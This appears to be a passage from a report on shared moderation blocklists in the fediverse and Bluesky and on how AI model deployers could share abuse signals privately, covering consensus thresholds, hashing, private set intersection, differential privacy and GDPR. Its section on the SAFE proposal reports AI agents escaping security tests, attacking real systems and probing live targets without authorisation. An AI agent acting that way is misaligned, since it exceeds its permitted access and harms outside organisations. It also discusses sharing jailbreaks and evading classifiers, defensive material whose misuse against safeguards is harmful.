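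**CARIAD** combines the blocks of large Mastodon providers that together serve about half of all accounts. IFTAS reviews each entry and gives every provider one vote. IFTAS's *Deprecation Notice CARIAD Domain Observatory Transition* (2026) offers versions with thresholds of 51%, 66% and 80%. IFTAS warns that the sources favour white and "global north" perspectives and that the list doesn't protect marginalised communities. Large providers are also reluctant to cut off other instances, though less reluctant when the instance is small. IFTAS has closed most of its services for lack of funding, according to Fediverse Report, but still maintains its lists.

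The Bad Space grew out of #FediBlock and, according to The Nexus' *Compare and contrast*, draws on a small number of communities, most of them led by trans and queer people. With its threshold of two, it once had more than 3,300 entries, nearly ten times as many as Tier-0. A lower threshold admits more mistakes, but it also lets a few communities warn about harassment that most large providers haven't noticed or don't consider serious enough to act on.

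**Fediseer** keeps spam separate from matters of opinion. dbzer0's *Fediseer* describes the chain of guarantees it uses for spam. A root instance guarantees others, which can guarantee further instances, and only guaranteed instances appear on the list of safe ones. If instance A gets a guarantee and then guarantees 20 spam instances, whoever guaranteed A can withdraw that guarantee. This removes A and all 20 spam instances at once, but it also removes any honest instance that depends on A for its guarantee.

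For everything else, instances publish endorsements, "censures" (strong disapproval) and "hesitations" (milder distrust). *Can we improve the Fediverse Allow-List Model?*, by Fediseer's founder dbzer0, explains that the site doesn't display the number of censures because many fascist instances might censure the same target, which shouldn't affect anyone else's opinion of it. Administrators instead choose instances they trust and retrieve those instances' combined censures. A censured instance can also publish a rebuttal.

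An instance's rating can depend entirely on which source an administrator relies on. The Nexus looked up the instance berserker.town, which every source for The Bad Space had acted against. On Fediseer, an administrator who relied on lemmy.blahaj.zone, which promises to protect minorities, would see a censure of berserker.town. One who relied on qoto.org, which promises not to censor unpopular ideas, would see an endorsement. More votes wouldn't resolve this disagreement, because the two instances have different standards.

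### Merging lists and overriding them

FediBlockHole is a program that downloads the lists an administrator has chosen, merges them and applies the result to one or more instances. An entry can carry one of three severities: "noop" (no action), "silence" or "suspend". Suppose that list A suspends an instance, list B silences it and list C doesn't mention it. The outcome depends on the administrator's settings:

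| Setting | Result |
|---|---|
| Use the strictest entry (the default) | Suspend |
| Use the mildest entry | Silence |
| Require all three lists to contain it | No block from the lists |
| Use the strictest entry, but local users follow accounts there | Silence until nobody follows them, then suspend |
| The instance is on the administrator's allowlist | No block from the lists |

The allowlist overrides every source, so FediBlockHole's documentation recommends that administrators put their own instance on it to avoid blocking themselves by accident. The softer treatment of instances with local followers gives people time to move their accounts before they lose contact. Administrators can also do a trial run that shows the changes without making them.

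The default setting makes corrections harder to pass on. Seirdy publishes a separate list of retractions, which FediBlockHole can read as "noop" entries, but under the default rule, a remaining "suspend" entry on any other list overrides the retraction. The mildest-entry setting solves this, but it also applies the most lenient entry in every other disagreement.

A list that takes every entry from every source also includes blocks made for personal reasons. Another maintainer, Oliphant, once published such a list, called "unified max". One source was a single-user instance whose administrator had blocked other instances for personal reasons, including discomfort with topics related to sex and romance. The administrator had warned the maintainers about this, but Seirdy encouraged Oliphant to use the blocklist anyway. The merged list then included instances that had done nothing wrong, and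 a critic pointed out that it could harm sex-positive queer communities. Oliphant later stopped producing it. The same source added only about a dozen entries to Tier-0, most of them uncontroversial, because Tier-0 required agreement from other lists and from Seirdy.

A warning that a list is unsuitable for automatic use offers little protection, because many people won't read it. Seirdy's lists therefore contain fake entries, with instructions in the documentation to delete them. If a large instance's published blocklist still contains these entries, its moderators probably imported the list without reading the instructions.

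### When agreement is only copying

A consensus rule can be extremely accurate if its sources make errors independently. Suppose each of 27 lists has a 5% chance of wrongly including a particular harmless server. The chance that exactly *j* lists do so is C(27, *j*) × 0.05^*j* × 0.95^(27 − *j*), where C(27, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* lists from 27. Summing this over *j* from 15 to 27 gives the chance that at least 15 lists wrongly include the server, which is about 3 in 10 trillion.

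Now suppose that 20 of the lists copy one source. If that source is wrong, all 20 are wrong together, and the entry passes the threshold of 15 without any help from the other seven. The chance of a wrong listing is therefore 5%, the same as for a single list. Partial copying also does a lot of damage:

| Lists that copy the same source | Chance that at least 15 of 27 wrongly list the server |
|---|---|
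| None | About 3 in 10 trillion |
| 5 | About 2 in a billion |
| 10 | About 6 in 100,000 |
| 15 or more | 5% |

An administrator who sees only the totals can't tell these cases apart. An entry on 20 of 27 lists has at least 74% agreement, which looks like strong evidence and would pass a 66% threshold. Raising the threshold to 20 lists wouldn't help. It is better to count all 20 copies as one vote, leaving eight independent votes. If five of those eight must agree, the chance of a wrong listing is about 1 in 65,000. The Nexus' *Blocklists in the fediverse* reports a similar suggestion to treat connected instances, such as those with the same moderators, as a single source.

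Copying can happen without anyone importing a list. The Nexus notes that if several administrators believe the same #FediBlock post without checking it, requiring several blocks adds no real protection. Copying also happens through combined lists such as Oliphant.Social, which now merges Tier-0, two IFTAS lists and a list called Garden Fence, with no threshold of its own. An administrator who subscribes to both Tier-0 and Oliphant's list and requires two matches will automatically accept every Tier-0 entry that Oliphant has copied.

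Published lists can also influence the sources they are compiled from. If a CARIAD source blocks an instance because CARIAD lists it, the measured agreement rises, which may lead more administrators to block it. IFTAS acknowledges that some entries could slowly approach 100% agreement this way. When it wrote its policy, no instance had reached 100%, and more than half of the sources shared fewer than 10% of the observed blocks. This suggests that copying hadn't become widespread, although it doesn't rule out copying among smaller groups of sources.

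Seirdy uses two safeguards. Seirdy raises the vote threshold when a new source's list looks too much like Tier-0 or another source's list. For this reason, Seirdy originally required 11 of 20 votes instead of 10, and later 15 of 27 instead of 13 or 14. Seirdy also requires every entry to be on Seirdy's personal list, so an entry's subject has to persuade only Seirdy to remove it from Tier-0, even if hundreds of instances have copied it. This makes corrections easier but gives Seirdy a lot of power.

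If maintainers named their sources, outsiders could check whether those sources copy each other. Seirdy doesn't name the sources for Tier-0, so that any blame for the list falls on Seirdy. Garden Fence looks for sources that act fairly independently, but stopped naming them in September 2024 because it was hard to find suitable servers that would agree to be listed publicly. Maintainers who don't name their sources could still publish how much the sources overlap, or when each one added an entry. If 19 sources added the same entry within a day of the first source, they probably copied it or reacted to the same post.

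Evidence helps even when the sources stay secret, because someone can check it regardless of how many lists repeat the claim. Seirdy once listed an instance, citing slurs by an administrator, then learned that one of the slurs might have been reclaimed and moved the instance to a less severe list. A vote count alone would have given Seirdy nothing specific to reconsider. However, Seirdy shares much of the evidence only with selected people because publishing it could lead to harassment.

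High thresholds also miss a lot of real abuse. If each of 27 independent lists has a 50% chance of including a harmful server, the chance that at least 15 include it is only 35%. If each has a 30% chance, the figure drops to 0.5%. A consensus list is a reasonable minimum, but administrators who rely on it alone will miss many harmful servers that only a few people have encountered.

### Bluesky's labelling services

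Bluesky, a social network with nearly 40 million users, lets users choose among sources of moderation. Services called "labelers" attach labels such as "spam" or "rude" to posts and accounts. The app then hides the content, shows a warning or just displays the label. Each label has a default action, which users can often change, so two people can accept the same label and treat the post differently.

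Bluesky's own labeler is on for everyone in its app, and anyone can run another. Willison describes one that labels people who attended private schools, and only its subscribers see the labels. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) notes that having to subscribe limits how many people these services reach.

In *Open or Blocked Skies?*, Sokoto, Balduf and colleagues (2026) counted 307 active labelers in an April 2025 snapshot of Bluesky. Community services had produced 34.5 million labels, compared with 12.3 million from Bluesky's official ones. These figures measure output, and a service can label millions of posts for almost no audience. Outsiders can't count a labeler's users because, according to Bluesky, subscriptions aren't public.

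Public subscription data for Bluesky's shared blocklists suggest that few people choose outside moderation when they have to look for it. Only 2.52% of users subscribed to a list. Sokoto and colleagues found 39,589 lists, but 56.4% had no subscribers. The 100 most popular lists accounted for 66.3% of subscribers and had 79 creators. A system that anyone can join can therefore still depend on a few dozen people. When one of them adds an account to a list, the app blocks it for every subscriber without asking.

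Additional labelers are useful because a single service may miss many harmful posts. Singh and colleagues checked 1,000 posts that Bluesky's own service had labelled and agreed with 83.7% of the decisions. In a separate random sample of 1,000 posts, they found 4.5 times as many harmful posts as the service had, so it caught about 22% of them. The researchers labelled the posts themselves, so some of the gap may come from a broader definition of harm.

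The lists also seem to reflect real differences in standards. Sokoto and colleagues trained a model to predict whether anyone had blocked a given user, and it was right 73.8% of the time, relying mostly on the user's popularity and activity. They also trained separate models for 858 lists, and over 90% performed better than the general one. The separate models should have had less of an advantage if the lists were noisy attempts to identify the same bad users. Averaging such lists into a single score would discard information about what each one is for.

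### What model deployers could adopt

The experience of Mastodon and Bluesky supports letting each deployer decide which entries in a shared list to apply. A host that serves security researchers might accept entries about stolen accounts but ignore entries about malware questions. The host also needs an allowlist for customers it has checked itself, and a trial mode that shows whom a new list would have blocked last week.

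Each entry should have a category and a suggested severity. In *Fediverse Blocklists*, Gehl criticises lists for being binary and for omitting their selection criteria, so the reader learns that someone has listed a server but not why. Deployers could use three severity levels: record the request, check it with a stricter classifier, or refuse it. When sources agree that something is suspicious but disagree on the severity, the middle level is a sensible default, because it limits the harm from a mistake without ignoring the warning.

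Each entry should also record the reason, the date, who first observed the problem and whether the reporting deployer checked it independently. Software could then count original observations instead of the number of lists that include the entry. The entry should also record which classifier flagged the problem, because 15 hosts running the same classifier may all wrongly flag the same nurse asking about overdoses, even though none of them copied another.

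For some categories, deployers could also agree on steps to take before listing anyone. IFTAS does this for instances that appear abandoned. It reports spam accounts to the instance and waits seven days, then contacts the administrator and waits another seven before trying email. A similar process would suit model hosts, because wrongly listing a host affects all its customers, but it would be far too slow for an account that is currently sending harmful requests.

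The case for these features is based mostly on moderators' requests and on mistakes that maintainers have documented. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Sokoto and colleagues tested whether the features reduce wrong blocks.

Model deployers have more difficulty checking one another's listings than Mastodon administrators do. A Mastodon administrator who doubts a listing can usually visit the instance and read its rules and public posts. One moderator told Zhang and colleagues that this was sometimes enough to get the "vibe". Model deployers don't see one another's traffic. If one reports that an account asked for help with malware, the others can't check this unless they receive the prompts, which may contain private information about the user or somebody else.

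Deployers will also reach the same judgment independently less often than Mastodon administrators do. A hostile Mastodon instance can bother hundreds of others in public, so many administrators can form their own opinion of it. Someone who misuses a model may use only one host at a time, so a rule that required reports from 15 of 27 hosts would almost never list the account. The network blocklists discussed earlier had a similar problem, since most entries appeared in only one feed. Deployers would often have to decide how far to trust a single report about an account.

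Altered model files and commercial hosts are closer to the Mastodon case. Anyone can download a public file and test it, or buy access to a host and send it test prompts. Several deployers could do this separately and publish their results without revealing anything about their users, so a consensus rule would be based on independent evidence.

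## Reporting abuse without exposing users

A deployer that warns others about an account has to reveal something about the user, and the best evidence is usually what that user typed. Email operators, security teams and large AI developers protect users mostly by limiting who receives a report. Cryptography can also limit what a report reveals, but it adds overhead and doesn't hide everything.

### How email complaints get back to the sender

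When someone marks a message as spam, the mailbox provider can notify the network that sent it. Email operators call this a complaint feedback loop. The practice was already more than a decade old when Falk (2011), in *Complaint Feedback Loop Operational Recommendations*, wrote down how operators ran it. It usually works like this:

1. The operator of a mail server registers its addresses or domains with the mailbox provider and shows that it controls them.
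2. A recipient marks one of its messages as spam.
3. The provider puts the complaint into a standard report and sends it to the operator.
4. The operator finds the account responsible and closes it, repairs a hijacked machine, or stops writing to the person who complained.

Operators originally used different formats, so recipients had to write custom software to read each one (Shafranovich, 2010, *Format for Feedback Reports*). The standard report has three parts: a note for people, fields for software (such as the type of complaint and the source address), and a copy of the message or its headers.

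Mailbox providers at first offered feedback only to other providers, according to the IESG, the group that approves internet standards. Access is wider now but uneven. One company, Validity, runs most of the current feedback loops, according to a list from M3AAWG, an industry group that works on messaging abuse. Signal Spam requires a paid membership, while Gmail provides only aggregate figures, so a small operator can see that complaints are rising but not which messages caused them. Abusix's *Mastering Complaint Feedback Loops* describes a newer standard, RFC 9477, that lets senders specify where complaints should go, so any receiver can report to a sender without an intermediary once both have adopted the standard.

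Feedback loops expose little because the report goes back to a network that has already handled the message. The main new information is who complained, and providers often remove that. A model host could similarly send an application it serves a request number, a time and a category such as "malware", and the application would look up which of its users was responsible. The host wouldn't need to know who the user was or cut off the whole application. But this doesn't warn any other host, and it fails if the application ignores complaints.

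### Groups that share security threats

Information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs) pass warnings between companies. Each ISAC serves one industry, such as banking or energy, and usually charges its members a fee. Members send in suspicious addresses, malware samples and descriptions of attacks, often with a label that limits who else may see them. A small company that qualifies and pays gets much the same alerts as a large one, but has fewer people to act on them.

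The closest equivalent among AI developers is the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They signed a voluntary sharing agreement in March 2025. According to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, the agreement covers weaknesses such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Members may use the shared information for only nine kinds of purpose, all related to safety or security. For example, a member could use a shared jailbreak to test its own safeguards.

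The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It doesn't give the number of reports or of attacks they helped to stop. The Forum plans to extend the arrangement to outsiders, "starting with other frontier AI companies". Small deployers of open-weight models currently get only what the Forum publishes, although it also hopes to distribute safety tools more widely.

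There are reasons to keep the group small. A collection of working jailbreaks would help a host test its filters, but it would help an abuser just as much, and anyone can become a deployer by downloading a model. Companies also worry about the law, and in testimony to a US House subcommittee in June 2026, the Forum's director asked for clearer guidance on what competitors may share under antitrust and export control rules (Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). Meserole also favoured strengthening existing channels over creating new ones, but stronger existing channels would do little for deployers who don't belong to any.

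| Arrangement | Who may join | What participants send | What a small deployer or operator gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email feedback loop | Operators that control the sending addresses or domains | Complaints, often with the message | Complaints about its own mail |
| ISAC | Organisations in one industry, usually for a fee | Signs of attacks, samples and advice | Members' alerts if it qualifies and pays |
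| Frontier Model Forum | Six large developers so far | Jailbreaks, threats and dangerous capabilities | Published guidance |

Governments also run information-sharing channels. In July 2026 the US set up a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services share software vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). The group includes developers of open-source models, but the White House didn't name them. Sharing vulnerabilities in a hospital's software, for example, is also different from reporting abusive accounts at a model host.

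Even a deployer that wants to report something may not know where to send it. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* found that channels for reporting flaws in AI systems are hard to find, collect different information and aren't connected. Someone who finds a jailbreak that works on five models has to report it five times. Email operators had a similar problem before they agreed on a standard report.

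### Why members may read reports but not write them

Writing a report takes time and mostly helps other deployers, since the author has already closed the account. Suppose a report costs $20 in staff time and saves each of 999 other deployers five cents. The others save about $50 in total, but the author loses $20 and would do better to read everyone else's reports without writing any, which economists call free riding.

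In a 2003 model of computer security, Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn found that sharing information can let companies reach the same level of protection for less money, but that each company has a reason to hold back unless it is rewarded for contributing. Competition can also discourage sharing. In 2008 Moore and Clayton compared lists of phishing sites from several sources, including two companies that banks paid to get such sites removed. Each company was unaware of many sites that others already knew about, and those sites stayed online longer as a result. Antivirus companies, by contrast, routinely exchanged malware samples even though they also competed.

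Free access doesn't guarantee contributions either. The US government's Automated Indicator Sharing service is free, but the number of threat indicators it shared fell by more than 90% between 2020 and 2022, according to the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security.

Volunteers can contribute new information about threats, but a system has to be able to use it. *Helping hands* (2022), by Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues, studied a group of over 4,000 volunteers who shared threats related to COVID-19. The group's blocklist mostly repeated existing industry sources, partly because an automated check rejected many submitted domains that other security services had not already flagged. Existing systems already covered only 25.1% of the pandemic-related entries, compared with 58.4% of the whole list. The volunteers were most useful on the topic they specialised in, but the check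 discarded much of that work.

Limiting reports to members who contribute, to prevent free riding, would exclude the small deployers who need help most, because they rarely see enough abuse to report any. It would also achieve little, since sharing a list with another deployer doesn't make it less useful to the others, and each additional deployer that blocks an abuser leaves the abuser with fewer services to use. Large hosts and routers handle most of the traffic, so getting them to contribute matters more than excluding free riders.

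Making contributions automatic seems more promising. The Distributed Checksum Clearinghouse does this for email, since a mail system can't get the total count for a message without reporting its own. This works because counting requires no judgement, but automatically sharing every classifier alarm would mostly spread false alarms.

### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) is the proposal most relevant to deployers. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition that NVIDIA launched in July 2026, published a draft of it on 4 August through the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat led the drafting. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not joined the Alliance.

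The draft responds to incidents in which AI agents broke out of security tests and attacked real systems, including OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face. Members would report an incident if an AI system accessed another organisation's system without permission, exposed confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected that this was unauthorised. They would also report some near misses. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) and Cybersecurity Dive describe the main deadlines:

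- **As soon as possible:** The member notifies affected organisations. It has 72 hours to tell customers about a credible exposure of their data.
- **Within four business days:** The member sends SAFE a confidential first report.
- **Within 30 days:** The member publishes a preliminary account, if security and legal constraints allow.
- **Within 90 days:** The member reports what it has fixed.

SAFE would then look for failures that recur across members. It could publish reusable tests, detection rules, machine-readable policies, and recommended settings. THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026) gives examples of possible advice after an agent reaches a real system by mistake. Operators could block outgoing network connections by default, list the targets an agent may contact, and stop the agent automatically when its permissions are unclear.

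Small deployers stand to gain more from SAFE than from the Frontier Model Forum. SAFE's proposed members include deployers and hosting companies, and anyone could presumably use the published tests and rules. A host with two employees would struggle to meet the reporting deadlines, but it could run a test that someone else wrote after an incident.

The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* compares SAFE to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports from pilots and other aviation workers. The US aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people promptly report to NASA. SAFE has no such protection, so a member could be giving evidence to someone who later sues it. Julien Soriano, a security executive at NVIDIA, told Axios there had been "very little pushback" on the proposal, though companies may become more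 cautious when they have an incident to report.

The two systems also collect different evidence. NASA's system relies on written accounts, from which staff can remove names. Justin Boitano, another NVIDIA executive, compared the software that runs an agent to an aircraft's flight recorder. SAFE members would preserve prompts, records of the agent's actions, identities and credentials, which are much harder to make anonymous.

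SAFE is still a proposal. When the Linux Foundation took over governance of the Open Secure AI Alliance in September 2026, the Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* was still inviting comments on the draft. There appears to be no public record since then of an adopted version or of any incident handled through SAFE.

### Lessons about failures and live signals about abusers

SAFE is designed to collect lessons. A typical lesson might be that agents kept attacking after they left a test environment because nobody had blocked their network access. That lesson is still useful months later, and other operators can apply it without knowing which company or user was involved. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs expects descriptions of behaviour, especially in near misses, to be the most valuable thing members share, because agents' failures often have "no signature to match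 and no fix to deploy" (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*).

A live signal identifies a particular abuser, such as an account that has just sought help with ransomware at one host and may try another within the hour. SAFE's deadline of four business days would be far too slow for these signals, which, like warnings about network scanners, are most useful within hours.

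| | Lesson about a failure | Live signal about an abuser |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Agents could reach the internet from a test environment | The customer with this phone number is asking for ransomware |
| Useful for | Months or years | Minutes to days |
| Needs to identify a person | No | Usually |
| Time to check it first | Weeks | Very little |
| Effect of an error | Deployers adopt a poor rule until someone corrects it | Several hosts may turn away an innocent customer |
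| Suitable recipients | Anyone, once editors remove private details | Deployers that can act on it and protect it |

Live warnings about customers and public reports of a host's own failures need separate channels. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less if participating could oblige them to report to a regulator. A host might similarly hesitate to send a quick warning about a customer if doing so meant it had to publish an account of its own failures within 30 days. Live warnings should also contain much less information than public reports. A host deciding whether to watch an account more closely needs an identifier, a category, a time, an expiry date and some indication of how the sender detected the abuse, but it rarely needs the prompt.

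### Why hashing an identifier does not hide it

Under European law, a prompt is personal data if it relates to an identifiable person. People type their medical history and their colleagues' names into chatbots, and applications add entire documents to their prompts. Many hosts promise not to store prompts, partly because stored prompts can leak. Together AI acknowledged in *Security event* (2026) that this had happened to some of its customers.

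A host that promises not to store prompts can still record signs of abuse. It can run its classifier when a request arrives, delete the text and store only the result, such as "account 4417, malware, five alarms in two days". Nobody can then check whether the alarms were right. Keeping flagged prompts for a week would solve this, but the host would have to tell customers about the exception, and most of the prompts it kept would probably be harmless.

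The signal still has to identify the user, but sharing a hash of an IP address or phone number doesn't reliably hide the original. Although nobody can run a hash function backwards, someone can hash every possible input and look for a match. There are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, IPv4 addresses. A high-end gaming graphics card can compute roughly 20 billion SHA-256 hashes a second, so it can try them all in about a fifth of a second.

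Other identifiers are only slightly better. There are at most 10 billion ten-digit phone numbers, and the same graphics card can try them all in half a second. A 16-digit payment card number has fewer unknown digits than its length suggests, because the first digits identify the bank and the last is a check digit. If an attacker tries 10,000 six-digit bank prefixes, nine unknown digits remain for each, and testing all 10 trillion candidates takes about eight minutes. Email addresses have no fixed length, but criminals already have lists of billions of them from earlier breaches.

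A keyed hash, which adds the same secret text to every identifier before hashing, keeps outsiders from reversing the hashes. But all members need the key to compare their hashes, so any of them can reverse the whole list, and one careless member among 1,000 can leak the key to outsiders.

Deployers could also use a deliberately slow hash function. If each hash takes a tenth of a second, trying every IPv4 address takes one processor core almost 14 years. But an attacker who rents 1,000 cores needs only five days, and every honest deployer also spends a tenth of a second on each new address it checks. Slow hashing makes the attack more expensive but doesn't make the list anonymous.

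### Looking up a hash prefix

A better design controls what each side learns from a lookup. The simplest method is to send only the beginning of the hash. Browsers have used versions of this to check web addresses against lists of dangerous sites, and password managers use it to check whether a password has appeared in a breach. For a list of abusive addresses it would work as follows:

1. The host computes the hash of a user's address.
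2. It sends the first 12 bits, which have 4,096 possible values, to the list's operator.
3. The operator returns every entry on the list that starts with those 12 bits.
4. The host compares the full hash with these entries on its own machine.

The operator learns only that the user is in a large group. The length of the prefix determines the size of that group and how much data the operator has to return. For a list with a million entries of 32 bytes each:

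| Bits sent | IPv4 addresses that share the prefix | Entries returned | Data per lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | About 16.8 million | About 3,900 | 125 kilobytes |
| 12 | About 1 million | About 244 | 7.8 kilobytes |
| 20 | About 4,100 | About 1 | About 32 bytes |

The protection is weaker in practice than these group sizes suggest. If the operator knows that a host serves only customers in one town, a group of 4,100 addresses from around the world may contain only one plausible user. Repeated lookups of the same prefix can also show when someone is active.

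Prefix lookup also protects only the users being checked. The 244 returned entries are complete hashes, so the host can reverse them and learn the addresses. It can collect the entire list by requesting all 4,096 prefixes.

If deployers accept that, downloading the list is often the better choice. A million entries take up 32 megabytes, so a daily copy is about 1 gigabyte a month. A host that makes a million 12-bit lookups without storing the answers would transfer about 7.8 gigabytes, and each lookup would still reveal something about its users.

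### Comparing two lists without showing them

Private set intersection lets two parties find the entries their lists have in common without revealing the others. A common version relies on a property of powers: raising a number to the power *a* and then to the power *b* gives the same result as doing it in the other order. Suppose a host wants to know which of its customers are on another deployer's list of abusers:

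1. Both use the same public function to turn each identifier into a number *h*.
2. The host picks a secret number *a* and sends *hᵃ* for each customer. All calculations keep only the remainder after division by a large prime number.
3. The other deployer picks its own secret *b*, raises each value it received to the power *b*, and returns the results in the same order. It also sends *hᵇ* for each entry on its own list.
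4. The host raises those entries to the power *a*.
5. If a customer is on the list, the same value appears in both sets, because (*hᵃ*)ᵇ = (*hᵇ*)ᵃ.

A small example uses the prime 23, with *h* = 5, *a* = 3 and *b* = 5. The host computes 5³ = 125, which leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 23. The other deployer then computes 10⁵, which leaves 19. In the other order, 5⁵ leaves 20, and 20³ also leaves 19. With numbers this small, anyone could find the secrets by trial and error. Real systems use numbers so large that no known method can find the secrets on an ordinary computer in any useful time.

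Each comparison takes a moderate amount of computing and data transfer. If the host has 10,000 customers and the list has a million entries, each side performs about 1,010,000 of these calculations, which takes one processor core less than two minutes at a tenth of a millisecond each. The list holder sends about 32 megabytes, most of which it can prepare in advance. But comparing every pair among 1,000 deployers would take 499,500 separate runs, so small deployers would probably compare their customers with a few large lists.

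The main advantage over hashing is that an attacker can't test guesses alone. Each guess has to go through the other deployer, which can limit how many it accepts. At 10,000 identifiers a day, a dishonest member would need almost 1,200 years to try every IPv4 address, but it could still check one person's phone number in a single attempt. The limit protects the list only if that deployer knows who is asking, since an attacker who joins under 1,000 names gets 1,000 times as many guesses.

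A match also reveals to the host, by design, that its customer used another service and was flagged there. The other deployer learns only how many customers the host checked. Payment cards are harder to compare because many hosts never receive the full card number. A payment company handles it and may give each host a different code for the same card, in which case hosts could compare cards only with that company's help.

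Designers can combine the two methods. Google's Password Checkup, which warns people about stolen passwords, used a short hash prefix to select part of a list, then ran a masked comparison within that part. With a 12-bit prefix, the list holder in the example would send about 244 masked entries per customer instead of a million, but it would learn the prefix.

| Method | What the list holder learns about unlisted customers | What the host learns about the list |
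|---|---|---|
| Download of a hashed list | Nothing | All of it, after reversing the hashes |
| Lookup by 12-bit prefix | Each is one of about a million possible addresses | All entries with the same prefix |
| Private set intersection | How many customers the host checked | Its size and the entries that match |

### Sharing counts with added noise

Some questions don't require identifying anyone. For example, to find out whether a new jailbreak has reached other hosts, a host needs only a total, such as the number of accounts that used the jailbreak last week. But even totals can expose people. If the count was 12 before a particular customer joined and 13 afterwards, an observer could guess that the customer used the jailbreak.

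Differential privacy reduces this risk by adding random noise. Its strength depends on a number called epsilon (ε). Adding or removing one account can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most *e*^ε. With ε = 0.5, the factor is about 1.65, so an observer can't infer much about one account. If each account adds at most one to the total, the publisher can provide this protection with noise from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1/ε = 2. The published total is then within 6 of the true one about 95% of the time.

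This noise barely affects a count of 400 but makes a count of 1 or 2 useless. Deployers can therefore use noisy totals to detect a spreading jailbreak, but not a single careful, persistent person.

Repeated publication weakens the protection because an observer can average out the noise. In the simplest accounting, the ε values add up, so publishing a weekly total with ε = 0.5 for a year gives a combined ε of 26. That guarantees almost no privacy for someone who appears in the total every week. Publishers have to release fewer totals or add more noise to each.

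If a central server adds the noise, it sees each host's true count. If 1,000 hosts each add their own noise before reporting, they don't have to trust the server, but the standard deviation of the noise in the total rises from about 2.8 to about 89. A true count of 400 could then appear as 250 or 550. Cryptographic methods can limit the server to seeing only the sum, so each host can add less noise, but the hosts then have to coordinate and handle members that drop out partway through.

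### What private inference hides from an abuse team

Private inference aims to prevent the host from reading prompts at all, which goes further than a promise to delete them. As *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) explains, the model runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the hardware that the machine's owner can't look into. The user's software first checks a certificate, signed by the hardware, that identifies the exact code running there. It then sends an encrypted prompt that only this code can read.

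The host's abuse team can still see the account, its payment details, the source address, and when and how much the customer uses the model. It can check customers against a blocklist or notice when an account suddenly sends 100 times its usual traffic. But it can't read a prompt to investigate an alarm, search old conversations for a new jailbreak, or give another deployer an example of the abuse.

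A host can put a safety classifier inside the protected area too. The classifier would read the prompt there and send out only a label, or refuse the request without reporting it. Users could verify from the certificate and the published code that nothing else gets out. But an abuser could download the classifier and practise evading it, and the host's staff could not correct a false alarm unless the user chose to show them the prompt.

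Each program inside the protected area can also introduce flaws. In November 2026 an attacker ran malicious code at the provider NEAR AI by combining a bug in its proxy with a weakness in SGLang, the program that served the models. NEAR AI had never set a password for SGLang's administrative functions. Volunteer reviewers had noticed this in August but missed the other problems that made the attack possible. A classifier would give reviewers more code to check, and Miller found only one professional audit of the software involved.

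Private inference is still a small part of the market. Providers that rely on it handle at most 0.5% of the text on OpenRouter. If it becomes common, filtering will have to happen inside the protected area or in the application, because the host will have little to share besides account details and addresses.

### What European data-protection law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to deployers in the European Union and to those elsewhere that offer services to people there. It exempts purely personal activities, such as running a model alone at home. The exemption is unlikely to cover a hobbyist who lets strangers use a server and then shares reports about them.

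A deployer first has to establish whether a signal contains personal data. Account numbers, phone numbers and, in most cases, IP addresses are personal data. A hash of one of these usually still counts as personal data for the deployer that made it. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that coded data may not be personal for a recipient with no reasonable means of identifying anyone. The ruling probably won't help much with blocklists, because recipients use them to recognise people. Model-file fingerprints and most detection rules contain no personal data, so deployers can share them without the restrictions that apply to personal data.

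Under the GDPR, deployers need a legal basis to share personal data. Abusers won't consent, so deployers would mostly rely on "legitimate interests". To use that basis, a deployer must have a lawful purpose and no less intrusive way to achieve it, and the users' interests must not outweigh the deployer's. The GDPR's preamble mentions preventing fraud and protecting networks as legitimate interests, which supports sharing signals about stolen credentials or malware more than it supports sharing a list of people who asked for sexual stories that one host prohibits.

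Two types of data have stricter rules. Legitimate interests alone don't justify processing information about health, religion, sexuality and some other sensitive subjects, which is a strong reason to leave prompts out of reports. Companies may process data about criminal offences only under official control or where EU or national law allows it. It's unclear whether this rule covers a classifier's alarm for "attempted fraud", and the answer may depend on the country. Replacing the label with a code such as "category 4" wouldn't change the answer if the recipients know what the code means.

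Before sharing begins, deployers would also have to:

- agree in writing who is responsible for what, if they run the list jointly;
- assess the risks to users first, since large-scale sharing of this kind is likely to need a formal impact assessment;
- tell users that they may share such data, with limited exceptions where telling a particular person would defeat the purpose;
- set an expiry date and have a way to correct errors;
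- use an approved legal mechanism if recipients are in countries whose protections the EU doesn't recognise as adequate.

The GDPR also restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score can itself be such a decision when another company relies heavily on it. Losing access to one chatbot is probably not significant enough, but losing access to every major host could be for someone whose business depends on them. The operator of a shared list might then be responsible as well as the hosts.

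Private set intersection and similar methods help deployers show that they share no more than necessary, but deployers still need a legal basis, because a match is information about a person.

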